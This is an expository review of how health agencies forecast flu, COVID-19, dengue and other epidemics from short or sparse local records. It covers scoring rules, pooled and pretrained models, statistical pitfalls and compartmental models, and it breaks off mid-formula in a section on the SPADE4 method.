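# Learning from Small Data Sets inside Larger Predictive Models in Epidemic and Health Forecasting

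## What counts as a small data set, and how health forecasts are judged

Epidemic forecasting means predicting how many people will fall ill, enter hospital or die from an infectious disease in the coming weeks or months. Health agencies use these forecasts to plan hospital staffing, vaccination campaigns and mosquito control. Forecasters make them from the counts that clinics, laboratories and hospitals report. Most forecasting methods work best with long records of those counts, but many agencies don't have them, because the disease or the reporting system is new, or because the place is so small that it sees only a handful of cases a week. Forecasters then try to combine the short local record with a model built on much more data from elsewhere, but the best way to do this is unsettled.

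In a typical case, a state health department wants to forecast, each week of the winter, how many influenza patients its hospitals will admit one, two, three and four weeks ahead. The hospitals have reported admissions for two seasons, so the department has 104 weekly counts. Many are summer counts near zero, and the newest are provisional because hospitals file late reports and correct old ones, a process called data revision. The local series that the department wants to forecast is called the target series. Other data are plentiful, such as admissions in the other states, two decades of doctor visits for flu-like illness, and records of other respiratory diseases. The larger body of data that a model draws on is called the source data.

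Dozens of research teams attempt this task every winter. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began FluSight, a yearly comparison of real-time flu forecasts from many teams, in 2013 (Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues, *Machine learning for data-centric epidemic forecasting*, 2024). *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) covers two seasons in which 26 teams forecast weekly hospital admissions one to four weeks ahead, for the nation and for individual states and territories. In mid-November 2026, 36 groups were contributing 46 forecasts to the combined forecast, or ensemble, according to CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026). The ensemble put national admissions for the week ending November 28, less than three weeks ahead, at between 8,300 and 34,400, a range whose upper end is about four times its lower end.

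### Four ways in which data can be small

The simplest kind of small data set is one with a short history. Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, had about 1,000 weekly values for visits for flu-like illness in each of ten US regions, but only about three seasons of flu hospital admissions. State-level admission counts go back only to 2020, and CDC shows none for the six months from late April to the end of October 2024, when mandatory reporting lapsed. Beesley, Murph and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning using 66 Diseases for Disease Forecasting Applications*, define a data stream as one disease as recorded by one reporting system. Visits and admissions are separate streams by this definition, so a long record of one does not lengthen the record of the other.

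Dengue records vary just as widely in length. *TREA-Net* (Shukla, Panja and colleagues, 2026) uses 835 weeks of counts from Colombia and 981 from Nicaragua. For Mexico and Malaysia, it gives the model only the first 78 or 104 weeks, to imitate a surveillance system one and a half or two years old, and keeps the later weeks for testing. The model uses 26 weeks of counts to forecast the next eight, and the last 20 weeks of each shortened record are set aside to check the fit. This leaves 25 heavily overlapping training examples from 78 weeks, or 51 from 104.

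Low counts vary more by chance, relative to their size, than high counts do. If admissions follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events, a place averaging 400 a week will typically see chance variation of about 20 either way, or 5 percent, while a place averaging four will see variation of about two, or 50 percent. Even ten years of such low counts may not be enough to tell whether a rise from three to six is the start of an epidemic. *Prior Knowledge-enhanced Spatio-temporal Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) describes the typical pattern as small numbers most of the time, then a surge within a short period. Incomplete reporting lowers the counts further. In 30 US states, fewer than 80 percent of hospitals reported for the week ending November 7, 2026, according to CDC.

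A long series with high counts can also contain few independent outbreaks. The department in the example has 104 weeks of data but only two winters, so it has only two observations of how high a flu season peaks. Daily reporting would give it seven times as many rows but no more outbreaks. One of the 40 epidemic data sets in *EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers COVID-19 in Italy. It has 1,542 daily values for each of 107 series, all from a single pandemic.

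Finally, a data set can be small because it covers few places. Data from fifty states give a forecaster some idea of how much flu seasons differ between states, and so of how unusual any one state is likely to be, but data from four regions give very little idea of how much regions differ. Places that share an epidemic are also not fully independent, so they add less information than the same number of independent places would.

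Six of the data sets from Panja and colleagues show how these kinds of smallness combine:

| Data set | Values per series | Series | Share of zeros | What the period spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles, US | 2,088 weeks | 50 | 2% | Forty years |
| COVID-19, Italy | 1,542 days | 107 | 12% | One pandemic, several waves |
| COVID-19, UK | 181 days | 4 | 27% | February to August 2020 |
| Zika, Mexico | 136 weeks | 29 | 75% | Under three years |
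| Dengue, Taiwan | 97 weeks | 21 | 23% | Under two years |
| Tuberculosis, China | 60 months | 31 | 0% | Five years |

The Chinese tuberculosis set has the fewest values per series, but none are zero. The Mexican Zika set has more than twice as many, but three-quarters of them are zero. A method that helps with short series will not necessarily help with series that are mostly zeros.

### What a larger model can be

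"Larger" has several meanings in this literature. It can refer to a pooled model, in which one set of parameters is trained on many series at once. In *Flusion*, a FluSight entry by Ray and colleagues, all three component models were trained jointly on many locations, and two of them were also trained on three different flu signals. Beesley and colleagues assembled a much broader collection, with 6,875 series on 66 diseases and more than two million weeks of non-zero counts.

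It can also refer to a time-series foundation model, a large model pretrained on very many series, most of them unrelated to health, and meant to forecast series it has not seen. Pretraining such a model takes hundreds of billions of data points, according to Kraemer, Tsui and colleagues (2025) in *Artificial intelligence for modelling infectious disease epidemics*. A health department can use the model zero-shot, meaning without changing any parameters, or fine-tune it by training some or all of its parameters further on the target series.

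Other models are large in scope but may have few parameters. Examples include a national flu model that a county applies to itself and a compartmental model, which tracks people as they move between states such as susceptible, infected and recovered. These models add theory about transmission, or evidence from a wider area, to a short local record. They count as large because of the knowledge behind them, and only sometimes because of their number of parameters.

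### How forecasts are scored

The usual score for single-number forecasts is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the gap between forecast and outcome. If two forecasts are 90 and 120 and both outcomes are 100, the errors are 10 and 20, and the MAE is 15.

A hospital planning its beds also needs to know the plausible worst case, so FluSight asks for ranges. One check on ranges is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated prediction interval. About 95% of outcomes should fall inside a forecaster's 95% intervals. High coverage alone doesn't show that a forecast is good, because a wide enough interval contains every outcome. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) re-examined flu forecasts from 2016–17 and found that one model's 80% intervals contained every outcome, which means they were too wide. Coverage is also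 hard to measure on a short record, because with 30 weekly forecasts, one more miss lowers it by over three percentage points.

The weighted interval score (WIS) combines width and misses in one number, and lower is better. Let *l* and *u* be the ends of an interval, *y* the outcome, and α the share of outcomes that should fall outside the interval (0.05 for a 95% interval). Each interval then receives a score:

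interval score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance by which *y* lies outside the interval)

The distance is zero if the outcome lies inside. The penalty for a miss is steeper for intervals that promised more certainty, 40 points per unit for a 95% interval against four for a 50% interval. With *m* for the median forecast and *K* for the number of intervals, the full score is

WIS = [½ × |*y* − *m*| + sum over intervals of (α/2) × interval score] ÷ (*K* + ½)

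Suppose the department forecasts a median of 100 admissions, a 50% interval of 80 to 120 and a 95% interval of 50 to 160, and 170 patients arrive. The median misses by 70, which is multiplied by 0.5 and contributes 35. The 50% interval is 40 wide and misses by 50, so its score is 40 + 4 × 50 = 240, which is multiplied by 0.25 and contributes 60. The 95% interval is 110 wide and misses by 10, so its score is 110 + 40 × 10 = 510, which is multiplied by 0.025 and contributes 12.75. The total is 107.75, and dividing it by 2.5 gives a WIS of about 43.1.

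A more cautious forecaster with the same median but intervals of 60 to 140 and 20 to 220 would have scored 36.0. If only 105 patients had arrived, the cautious forecast would have scored worse than the narrower one, at 11.0 against 6.1. The WIS is a "proper" score, meaning that forecasters cannot expect to improve their score by reporting anything other than what they believe.

The choice of score matters most when an outcome lies far outside what forecasters expected. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts for an outcome of 190, one centred on 60 with a wide spread and one centred on 80 with a narrower spread. The older logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the exact outcome, rates the first as better. The WIS rates the second as better because its ranges were closer to the outcome (88.9 against 105.3, where lower is better; Bracher, Ray and colleagues,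 2022, *Correction*). Bracher and colleagues expect such large misses more often for COVID-19 deaths than for seasonal flu, which has more historical data. By the same reasoning, they should also be more common in forecasts for a new surveillance system.

A score is hard to interpret on its own, so forecasts are usually compared with a persistence baseline, which repeats the last observed value. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* used one that predicted the same number of cases or deaths as in the week before. The WIS of a single-number forecast equals its absolute error, so it can be compared with the WIS of a probabilistic forecast. If 140 patients had arrived the week before in the example, the persistence baseline would have scored 30 and beaten both of the more elaborate forecasts. The baseline is harder to beat than it looks, and only six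 of 23 FluSight models did so in 2021–22.

### The open problem and five answers to it

A forecaster has a target series too short or too sparse to support a flexible model, and a larger model built on source data. The problem is how to combine them so that forecasts of the target series score better than those from the local data alone, the larger model alone and the persistence baseline. All three comparisons are necessary. Even if the combination beats the baseline, it has gained nothing from the local data unless it also beats the larger model, and nothing from borrowing unless it also beats a purely local model.

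Researchers describe this question as open. Shukla and colleagues come closest to the formulation above, since their "central problem" is how to transfer knowledge from data-rich regions to a differently structured, data-scarce system with minimal local adaptation. Lau, Metcalf and colleagues (2026), in *Toward AI foundation models for epidemics*, ask more broadly whether one pretrained model could learn "the shared principles of infectious disease dynamics" and apply them to many pathogens and places. They think this goal is increasingly plausible and hope such a model would need very little local data, though they also developed an early one, CAPE. Jafari and colleagues are more cautious. They write that the role of foundation models in operational epidemic forecasting is "still unclear", partly because earlier tests often used a single national series and horizons of 24 to 60 weeks, whereas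 the CDC's operational targets are one to four weeks ahead. *Survey on mathematical modeling of infectious disease dynamics* lists "low-data regimes" among the directions for future work.

*Leveraging AI for infectious disease modelling and public health decision making* (Kraemer, Tornimbene and colleagues, 2026), an account of a World Health Organization forum, reports that models from rich, well-documented settings "often fail to generalise" to others, and that benchmarks are hard to define where data are sparse. The places that most need to know whether borrowing from data-rich settings works are therefore the least able to test it.

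Specialists also disagree about which models cope with scarce data. Rodríguez and colleagues list sparse data as a weakness of purely mechanistic models, while Shukla and colleagues hold that such models can stay informative when observations are few. Transfer learning uses what a model learned from source data to improve forecasts of the target series. Rodríguez and colleagues call it an effective solution for limited data, but Beesley and colleagues call the possibility of negative transfer, in which added source data makes those forecasts worse, a "major concern".

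Forecasters have proposed five main ways to handle small data sets. The first is to fit a small model, with few parameters, to the local data without using a larger model. The second, partial pooling or shrinkage, estimates many places together and pulls each local estimate toward the group average, more strongly where local data are few. The third trains a model on related data from other places, reporting systems or diseases and applies it to the target series. The fourth starts from a large pretrained model and uses it zero-shot or after fine-tuning. The fifth is a hybrid that joins a large model to a mechanistic one and uses the local record only for a small correction. In the dengue work of Shukla and colleagues, that correction consists of two numbers.

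## Why scarce local data makes a large model worse

A large model can fail on a short or sparse target series for several unrelated reasons, so a remedy for one may not help with another. Rodríguez and colleagues list difficulty with sparse and poor-quality data among the main weaknesses of general-purpose sequence models, such as recurrent neural networks and transformers, when forecasters apply them to epidemics without adapting them.

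### Too many parameters for the data

Statisticians divide the expected squared error of a forecast into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that remains on average because the form of the model is wrong, as when a forecaster fits a straight line to an epidemic curve. Variance measures how much the forecast would change if the forecaster fitted the same model to another sample from the same process. Noise is the scatter of outcomes around their expected value, and it remains even if the model is right. A model with many parameters can fit more shapes and so has less bias, but the forecaster has to estimate each parameter from the data, and the errors in those estimates add to the variance.

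A model overfits when it fits chance patterns that will not recur, and in linear regression the effect on error can be calculated exactly. If a forecaster fits *p* coefficients to *n* observations by least squares, the form of the model is right, and the noise is independent with variance σ², the average squared error is σ²(1 − *p*/*n*) on the data used for fitting and σ²(1 + *p*/*n*) on new outcomes with the same inputs. With 104 weeks of data and four coefficients, these errors are 0.96σ² and 1.04σ². With 52 coefficients, they are 0.5σ² and 1.5σ², so the error on new outcomes is three times the error on the fitted data.

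The larger model can still be more accurate if the smaller one is biased. If the four-coefficient model leaves out an influence that adds 0.2σ² to its error, its error at 104 weeks is 1.24σ², still below the larger model's 1.5σ². The two errors are equal at 240 weeks, and by 1,040 weeks the larger model's error is lower, at 1.05σ² compared with 1.20σ². Neural networks do not follow this formula exactly, because their training methods constrain the parameters, but the same trade-off applies to them.

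Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019), in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, looked for such a crossover in 90 series from several fields, each cut to 1,000 observations. They fitted five statistical methods and five machine learning methods to the first 18 observations, forecast the next one, added it to the training data and repeated this to the end of the series. The statistical methods ranked better on average up to about 144 observations, and the machine learning methods ranked better after that. When the task was to forecast 18 steps ahead, the machine learning methods only drew roughly level. The differences were modest. Over the whole one-step experiment, the best machine learning method had an average rank of 5.11 among the ten methods, and the best statistical method had 5.26. They tested no neural networks and do not propose a general threshold.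 For weekly data, 144 observations cover less than three years, and many health data streams are shorter than that.

*When climate variables improve the dengue forecasting* (2024) found a similar pattern in a single dengue series from Natal, Brazil. Its random forest, which averages many decision trees, made considerable errors when trained on less than 55 percent of the 193-week record, or about 106 weeks. With training sets that short, versions that also used climate data did better than the version that used dengue counts alone. Error fell with more training data, then rose again once training took up more than 90 percent of the record, but by then fewer than 20 weeks remained for testing. The test weeks changed with every training length, so the differences in error partly reflect which weeks were hard to forecast.

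A model that learns whole seasons has even fewer observations. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes a model that learns to produce complete flu seasons across the US. It had only 20 real examples, 13 from one surveillance system and seven from another. The developers added 1,240 seasons simulated by mechanistic models. A mix of 30 percent real and 70 percent simulated data worked best of those they tried.

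### Neighbouring weeks repeat each other

The regression formula assumes independent observations, but flu admissions this week are usually close to last week's. The simplest description of this is a first-order autoregressive series, in which each week's deviation from the long-run average equals *r* times the previous week's deviation plus a new random shock. For estimating the long-run average, *n* such weeks are worth only about

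effective *n* = *n*(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)

independent observations. At *r* = 0.9, the 104 weeks of the state health department in the earlier example are worth 104 × 0.1/1.9, or about 5.5. At *r* = 0.5 they would be worth about 35. A forecaster who treated the 104 weeks as independent would make the margin of error for the average more than four times too small.

The formula applies to the average, but not to everything a model has to learn. The same series gives a fairly precise estimate of *r*, with a standard error of about √((1 − *r*²)/*n*), or 0.04. Two years of data are therefore enough to learn that next week will resemble this week, which is all that the persistence baseline uses. To do better than the baseline, a larger model also needs to learn how high a typical winter peak is and when it occurs, and two years of data are too few for that.

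Overlapping training examples can hide how little data there is. With the method of Beesley and colleagues, a 104-week record yields more than 90 examples, all from the same two winters. In *Forecasting Influenza Outbreaks in Boroughs and Neighborhoods of New York City*, Yang, Olson and Shaman (2016) had almost 300 weeks of data but only seven outbreaks, two of them waves of the 2009 pandemic. Because there were so few, they let their comparison method, which matches the current season to similar ones, use later outbreaks to forecast earlier ones.

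### Chance in small counts

Poisson variation limits how much any model can gain. Its standard deviation is 50 percent of the average at four admissions a week but only 5 percent at 400. Suppose that expected admissions rise by 20 percent in a week, from 400 to 480 in a large place and from 4 to 4.8 in a small one. In the large place, a forecaster who knew the new expected value exactly would have a mean absolute error of about 17, compared with about 80 for the persistence baseline, which repeats last week's count. In the small place, the errors would be about 1.7 and 2.5. Knowing the expected value therefore removes nearly 80 percent of the baseline's error in the large place but only about 30 percent in the small one.

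Whether an error is irreducible depends on what the forecaster knows. In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) separate "epistemic" error, which better data or a better model could remove, from "aleatoric" error, which is inherent randomness. They argue that nobody can tell how much of the remaining error is aleatoric, since an unmeasured variable might explain some of it. A forecaster who sees only weekly counts cannot foresee four admissions from one nursing home, but one who knows about the outbreak there might. For a health department with a fixed set of data, however, the Poisson figure is a reasonable lower bound on the error. The lowest achievable error is often higher, because infections come in clusters and clustered counts vary more than independent ones.

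Incomplete reporting makes the noise worse. Abeliuk, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability limit of partially observed systems*, consider a system that records each case with probability *p*. If *X* is the true weekly count, the recorded count has variance

*p*² Var(*X*) + *p*(1 − *p*) E[*X*]

where E[*X*] is the average of *X*. The first term is the real rise and fall of the epidemic, and the second is noise from missing cases at random. Take a place with 40 infections a week on average, a standard deviation of 20 and a week-to-week correlation of 0.9, where one infection in ten enters the record. The recorded variance is 4 + 3.6 = 7.6, so almost half of it is noise, and the correlation between one recorded week and the next drops from 0.9 to about 0.47. In a place a hundred times as large with the same relative swings, the correlation stays at 0.89.

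Abeliuk and colleagues checked this by randomly deleting cases from weekly state-level records of eight diseases. Correlation between weeks fell as the formula predicts, and the series became more irregular. They also prove that an outside signal, such as search-engine data, cannot fully restore what is lost. The loss varies in practice, though. The correlation between state flu activity and Google Flu Trends, an estimate of flu from search queries, hardly changed as they removed cases, because flu rises and falls so steeply that the first term outweighs the second. The limit matters most for diseases and places with low, fairly flat counts.

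### Evidence by size of place

The largest test of forecasts across places of different size is *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024). It evaluated 9.7 million real-time forecasts of weekly cases, one to four weeks ahead, for the nation, the states and 3,143 counties in five groups by population. It divided each team's weighted interval score by that of a persistence baseline, so a ratio below one means the team beat the baseline. For most teams this ratio rose as places got smaller. Eleven teams beat the baseline at the national level, but only seven of 22 did at the state level. Lopez and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to the larger role of chance in small populations.

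Random noise in the outcomes affects the baseline too, so it should shrink a good model's lead without turning it into a loss. But LANL-GrowthRate beat the baseline for the nation and the states and did worse than the baseline in the smaller counties, so chance alone does not explain the whole decline. A likely cause is statistical variance, because models that estimate a growth rate from small counts project random ups and downs into the future, while the baseline projects no change. Part of the problem seems avoidable, since three teams did relatively better in smaller places and the hub's ensemble, a median of all teams' forecasts, kept nearly the same lead over the baseline at every scale.

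Hospital forecasts from California show a similar pattern. *Assessing the accuracy of California county level COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts* (White, McCorvie and colleagues, 2023) followed 55 counties for a year and measured errors as a share of each county's normal hospital capacity. The ensemble's errors were larger and more variable in less populous counties. However, fewer models covered those counties, so their ensembles were also weaker. In a smaller study, *Spatial-Temporal Relationship Between Population Mobility and COVID-19 Outbreaks in South Carolina* reports a three-day accuracy of 98.7 percent for the state and between 69.0 and 93.3 percent for five of its counties.

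Local data can still give a small place a better forecast than state data can. In *Local Influenza Forecasts Outperform State-Level Forecasts in the United States*, Kim, Pasco and colleagues (2026) forecast the share of emergency visits due to flu in 173 health service areas, which are groups of counties that share hospitals. They ran the same machine learning model on local data and on state data and scored both against local outcomes. One week ahead, the forecasts from local data had a 39.2 percent lower weighted interval score (WIS, where lower is better) on average and were more accurate in 98.8 percent of areas. Four weeks ahead, their WIS was 6.5 percent lower. The test was retrospective, and the model was trained partly on later seasons when it forecast earlier ones. Kim and colleagues also left out every area with fewer than 250,000 people because the data were too noisy, so the result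 does not cover the places where count noise is worst. They also note that FluSight evaluations show no simple relation between a state's population and the accuracy of its forecasts. Most states are large enough that other differences affect accuracy more than population does.

Yang and colleagues compared separate compartmental models for each locality in New York with a network model that linked the localities through estimated commuter flows. The network model generally improved forecasts for the five boroughs but generally worsened them for 42 neighbourhoods of about 200,000 people each. Outbreaks in the boroughs rose and fell almost together, while some neighbourhoods peaked weeks apart, so the links may have been wrong at the finer scale. The network model did help predict when a neighbourhood outbreak would begin, particularly while the local signal was still weak.

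### Large places dominate a pooled model

Training on many places at once brings a further problem, because a pooled model is fitted to reduce the total error, or loss, over all of them. If forecasts are off by 10 percent in a place with 400 admissions and by 50 percent in a place with four, the errors are 40 and 2 admissions. With squared errors, the large place adds 1,600 to the loss and the small one adds 4, so a slight improvement in the large place reduces the loss more than a perfect forecast in the small one would. *Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting* (2020), which presents a model for US states and counties, reports that with equal weights "the locations with the high case counts dominate the learning". It adds that users often want this, and that a forecaster who wants something else can change the weights.

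The usual remedy is to put all series on a common scale, for example by dividing each by its average. This gives the small place as much weight as the large one, but it also gives more weight to the small place's noise. After rescaling, chance variation has a variance of 0.25 in the small place and 0.0025 in the large one, so the small place contributes a hundred times more noise to the loss. Rescaling also removes information about the size of the original counts. A rise from 1.0 to 1.5 may be a change from four to six admissions, which often happens by chance, or from 400 to 600, which is almost certainly an outbreak.

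Beesley and colleagues divide each series by its latest value, and in one of their three model types they smooth that value first. Without smoothing, a place that averages four admissions has a rescaled average of 2 if the latest count was two, and 0.67 if it was six. If the latest count is zero, they do not rescale. They expect other reasonable scalings to give similar overall results, but they did not compare any. A forecaster can avoid some of the damage by giving the model the original level as an extra input, or by using a loss based on a count distribution. A Poisson loss, for example, in effect divides each squared error by the expected count, which turns the 1,600 and 4 above into 4 and 1.

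### Zeros, revisions and changed rules

In a series that is mostly zeros, the data rarely show whether anything has changed. If counts follow a Poisson distribution and three-quarters of weeks are zero, the average is about 0.29 cases a week, and the next ten weeks will all be zero about 6 percent of the time even if the risk stays the same. Ten zeros could also mean that transmission has stopped or that a clinic has stopped reporting. Zeros also distort training. When more than half of all outcomes are zero and the model has no useful signal, predicting zero every week gives the lowest mean absolute error, but that forecast would never warn of an outbreak. Long runs of zeros can also make a method's estimates unstable, which is why Panja and colleagues left one classical method out of their benchmark.

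Revisions can do the most harm when the record is short, because one corrected figure is then a large part of the evidence. If a county that has reported 50 deaths a day adds 400 older deaths to a single day's count, the raw series shows a ninefold rise. Something similar happened on April 14, 2020, when New York State raised the death counts of four New York City counties in one step. In *Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts* (2020), the forecasts for those counties jumped and their intervals widened, and they recovered only after the recorded counts had settled. Earlier in the epidemic, when the model had very few deaths to train on, its forecasts had been far too low.

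Routine revisions are smaller but more regular, so a model can learn to anticipate them if old versions of the data exist. In *Pancasting*, a thesis on flu forecasting from provisional data, Brooks (2020) found that predicting how recent figures would change improved forecasts, especially of whole-season features such as the peak. A new reporting system has no old versions to learn from. Revisions do not seem to have been the main difficulty for the COVID-19 case forecasts, though. When Lopez and colleagues repeated part of their analysis without the revised weeks, the results were essentially unchanged.

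Changes in reporting rules limit how much a longer record can help. The definition of a COVID-19 case varied between states and over time, and home tests later left many infections out of the counts. For this reason, *Online detection and quantification of epidemics*, which describes a tool for spotting outbreaks, advises against automatically using all available years. Models of flu deaths typically use the last five years of data, a compromise between capturing the seasonal pattern and keeping up with recent trends.

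### Choosing a model on too little evidence

Forecasters usually choose a large model's type, size and training settings by comparing candidates on weeks held back from training. Suppose that ten candidates are equally good, each with a true average error of 100, and that weekly errors have a standard deviation of 40. Over 20 independent weeks, the measured averages will scatter around 100 with a standard error of about 9, and the best of the ten will score about 86 by chance. If the errors in neighbouring weeks have a correlation of 0.5, the 20 weeks provide only as much information as fewer than seven independent weeks, and the best score will be about 76. The forecaster would then expect an average error nearly a quarter below its true value. Real candidates tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the effect, but searching through more settings increases it.

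In the California counties, the best model could change from one wave to the next. In Trinity County, one of the smallest, a simple growth model was most often the best during the Alpha and Omicron waves, and a more elaborate model from Columbia University was best during Delta. The simple model came fourth in the overall comparison but first in twelve counties. White and colleagues suggest choosing or weighting models by their past local performance, but with only three waves to learn from, it is hard to tell which of the locally best models really suit their counties. In very small counties, some models had an error of exactly zero, which makes the ratio of two models' errors zero or infinite, so White and colleagues dropped seven counties from the comparison of error ratios.

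The weights in an ensemble are also parameters, so they too are hard to estimate from little data. In the COVID-19 hub, an ensemble that weighted teams by past performance did no better than the plain median. Lopez and colleagues think the likely reasons include limited historical data and changes in which teams took part. Beesley and colleagues avoided tuning on limited data by leaving their neural network at its default settings. This kept them from choosing settings that worked well only by chance, but other settings might have produced better forecasts.

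### What more source data can and cannot cure

Borrowed data help most by reducing variance. If a forecaster adds nine similar places with 104 independent weeks each to the 52-coefficient regression above, the variance term falls from 0.5σ² to 0.05σ², though any mismatch between the places adds bias. *Flusion* had only a few years of history for its target, and its strong performance came mainly from joint training on several signals and places, probably because the added data reduced variance. Borrowed data can also make model selection more reliable by providing more outbreaks on which to compare the candidates.

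When seasons are scarce, the kind of data added matters more than the amount. Suppose the department adds data from 49 other states, and the states' departures from a normal season have a correlation of 0.6 in any one winter. The average of *k* values with this correlation is as precise as the average of *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.6) independent ones, so 50 states provide about as much information about how winters vary as 1.6 unrelated states would. The added states help much more with estimating how states differ. Learning about unusual winters requires data from more winters, which an older data stream can supply even if it measures something slightly different.

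More data does not stop large places from dominating the training loss, and adding more large places makes the problem worse unless the forecaster changes the weights. Data from other places can show how reports are usually revised in similar systems, but they cannot show that a hospital in the target area changed its reporting last week. They also cannot remove random variation in counts. If the expected number of admissions is four, even a perfect model will miss by about 1.6 on average. Borrowing data can only improve the estimate of the expected number and help set realistic intervals around it.

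A department can reduce count noise by forecasting a larger total. At four admissions a week, chance variation is 50 percent of the average for a single week but 25 percent for a four-week total of 16. Combining places also reduces this noise, but it has drawbacks. *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks* reports that aggregating over several outbreaks can make them less predictable, and Kim and colleagues found that some local flu peaks came more than five weeks before or after their state's peak.

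## The case for small models fitted to local data

A health department with two winters of case counts can fit a model with two or three parameters using only its own record. Because there are so few parameters to estimate, chance patterns in the data affect the forecast less. The model's assumptions then have to supply what the record lacks. Two weeks of rising counts don't show when the rise will end, but in a model where infection uses up susceptible people, the curve must eventually turn down. Each parameter also has a meaning, such as the number of days a patient stays infectious, so staff can compare its fitted value with what doctors know and reject a fit that makes no sense.

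### How a compartmental model forecasts

The simplest compartmental model divides a population into the shares who are susceptible (*s*), infected (*i*) and recovered or dead (*r*). Three equations describe how the shares change over time:

d*s*/d*t* = −β*si*

d*i*/d*t* = β*si* − γ*i*

d*r*/d*t* = γ*i*

The transmission rate β sets how fast infected people infect susceptible ones. The recovery rate γ is one divided by the average infectious period. Their ratio, β/γ, is the basic reproduction number R₀, the average number of people an infected person would infect if everyone else were susceptible.

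To make a forecast, the department picks values for β, γ and the number of people infected at the start, solves the equations day by day, and multiplies new infections by the share that doctors report. It adjusts the values until the result matches its counts as closely as possible, then continues solving the equations for future dates. With β = 0.21 and γ = 0.07, infections at first grow at a rate of β − γ = 0.14 a day and double every five days. Growth slows as susceptible people become scarcer, and infections peak when *s* has fallen to γ/β, which is one-third here.

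### Same early growth, different epidemics

Early counts reveal the difference β − γ, but the final size of the epidemic depends on the ratio β/γ. Many pairs of values have the same difference and different ratios, which statisticians call an identifiability problem. Weitz and Dushoff (2014), in *Post-death Transmission of Ebola*, give an example in which cases grow at a rate of 1/28 a day, doubling about every 19 days. Three quite different diseases fit such data equally well. The share *z* of the population that each would eventually infect follows from the equation *z* = 1 − e^(−R₀*z*):

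| Infectious period | β per day | R₀ | Share eventually infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.107 | 1.5 | 58% |
| 28 days | 0.071 | 2.0 | 80% |
| 42 days | 0.060 | 2.5 | 89% |

A forecast for next week would be nearly the same in all three cases, so the problem matters much more for long-range planning than for the one-to-four-week forecasts the CDC asks for.

Waiting for data up to the peak of an epidemic can still leave R₀ uncertain. In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) simulated an epidemic in a city of ten million with β = 0.21 and γ = 0.07, so the true R₀ was 3. They added random noise to the daily counts up to the peak, around day 120, refitted the model, and repeated this 1,000 times. More than half the population had caught the disease by the peak, yet the estimates of R₀ ranged from 1.88 to 5.01. These correspond to 76 and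 99 percent of the population eventually being infected. The estimated growth rate hardly varied. The noise level, chosen for illustration, was high, with a standard deviation of about 32,000 cases a day throughout, compared with a peak of about 290,000 daily infections.

Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, found that R₀ and the final size were hard to learn even with much less noise. They calculated how much more probable the true value of each quantity becomes as daily data arrive. In their main example, the true growth rate became more than 25 times as probable after five days. The true height and timing of the peak showed a similar increase only around the peak itself, when a forecast of it is of little use. Slow and mild outbreaks were the hardest to learn from.

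### What prior knowledge adds

A prior distribution describes which parameter values a forecaster considers plausible before seeing the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each set of values by the probability of the observed counts under those values. Where the counts cannot separate β from γ, the prior determines their individual estimates. Early on, one good piece of outside information can be enough, because the counts determine β − γ and a prior on the infectious period then determines β.

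Without a prior, fitting the model to New York City's first two weeks of COVID-19 data gave an implausibly short infectious period. Melikechi and colleagues used cases reported up to March 14, 2020, and assumed that one infection in 20 was reported. Their best fit had γ = 4.22 per day, which means that people stayed infectious for less than six hours on average. As they raised the assumed reporting share from 1 to 25 percent, R₀ rose from 1.03 to 3.58, while β − γ stayed between 0.59 and 0.66. A prior that kept the infectious period above three days would have ruled out every one of these fits except the one that assumed 25 percent. Anyone who knows the disease can also see that six hours is wrong, but they could not check the weights of a neural network this way.

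For Ebola in 2014, doctors already had most of the information needed to estimate R₀. Infected people became infectious after an average of 8 to 12 days and stayed so for 5 to 9 days before recovery or death. If cases grow at a rate of 1/21 a day, then R₀ = (1 + latent period/21) × (1 + infectious period/21), which lies between 1.7 and 2.2 for those ranges. But a prior on these periods cannot correct a model that leaves out a route of transmission. People also caught Ebola from the bodies of the dead, and Weitz and Dushoff show that ignoring this route leads to underestimates of R₀. Epidemiologists could not tell from early case counts how much of the spread came from burials.

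Fitting such models no longer takes much specialist programming. Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues (2025) present *Epydemix*, a free software package that includes approximate Bayesian calibration. In this technique, the forecaster draws sets of parameters from the prior, simulates an epidemic with each, and keeps those whose output resembles the data.

### SPADE4, a forecast without transmission equations

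A compartmental model can also have the wrong compartments. Saha, Ho and Tran (2022) therefore dropped the transmission equations in *SPADE4* and tried to learn a one-week forecasting rule from the case curve alone.

Saha and colleagues began with delay embedding. An epidemic depends on quantities that nobody counts, such as the number of people incubating the disease. Takens' theorem, published in 1981, shows that under certain conditions 2*d* + 1 successive values of one observed quantity preserve the structure of a system of *d* variables. Saha and colleagues took *d* = 4 from the SEIR model, which includes a stage for exposed people who are not yet infectious. So they described each day by nine numbers, the counts for that day and the previous eight, and estimated how fast the count was changing that day.

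The next step was to find a function that turns the nine counts into the rate of change. For this they used random features. Each feature multiplies the nine counts by nine random weights, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. The random weights stay fixed, and only the coefficient that each feature receives in the final sum has to be learned from the data. With 54 days of data, the method creates 2,700 features but has only 46 examples to fit, so ordinary regression could match the examples perfectly in endless ways. Sparse regression instead chooses the coefficients *c* that minimise

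sum of squared errors + λ × sum of |*c*|

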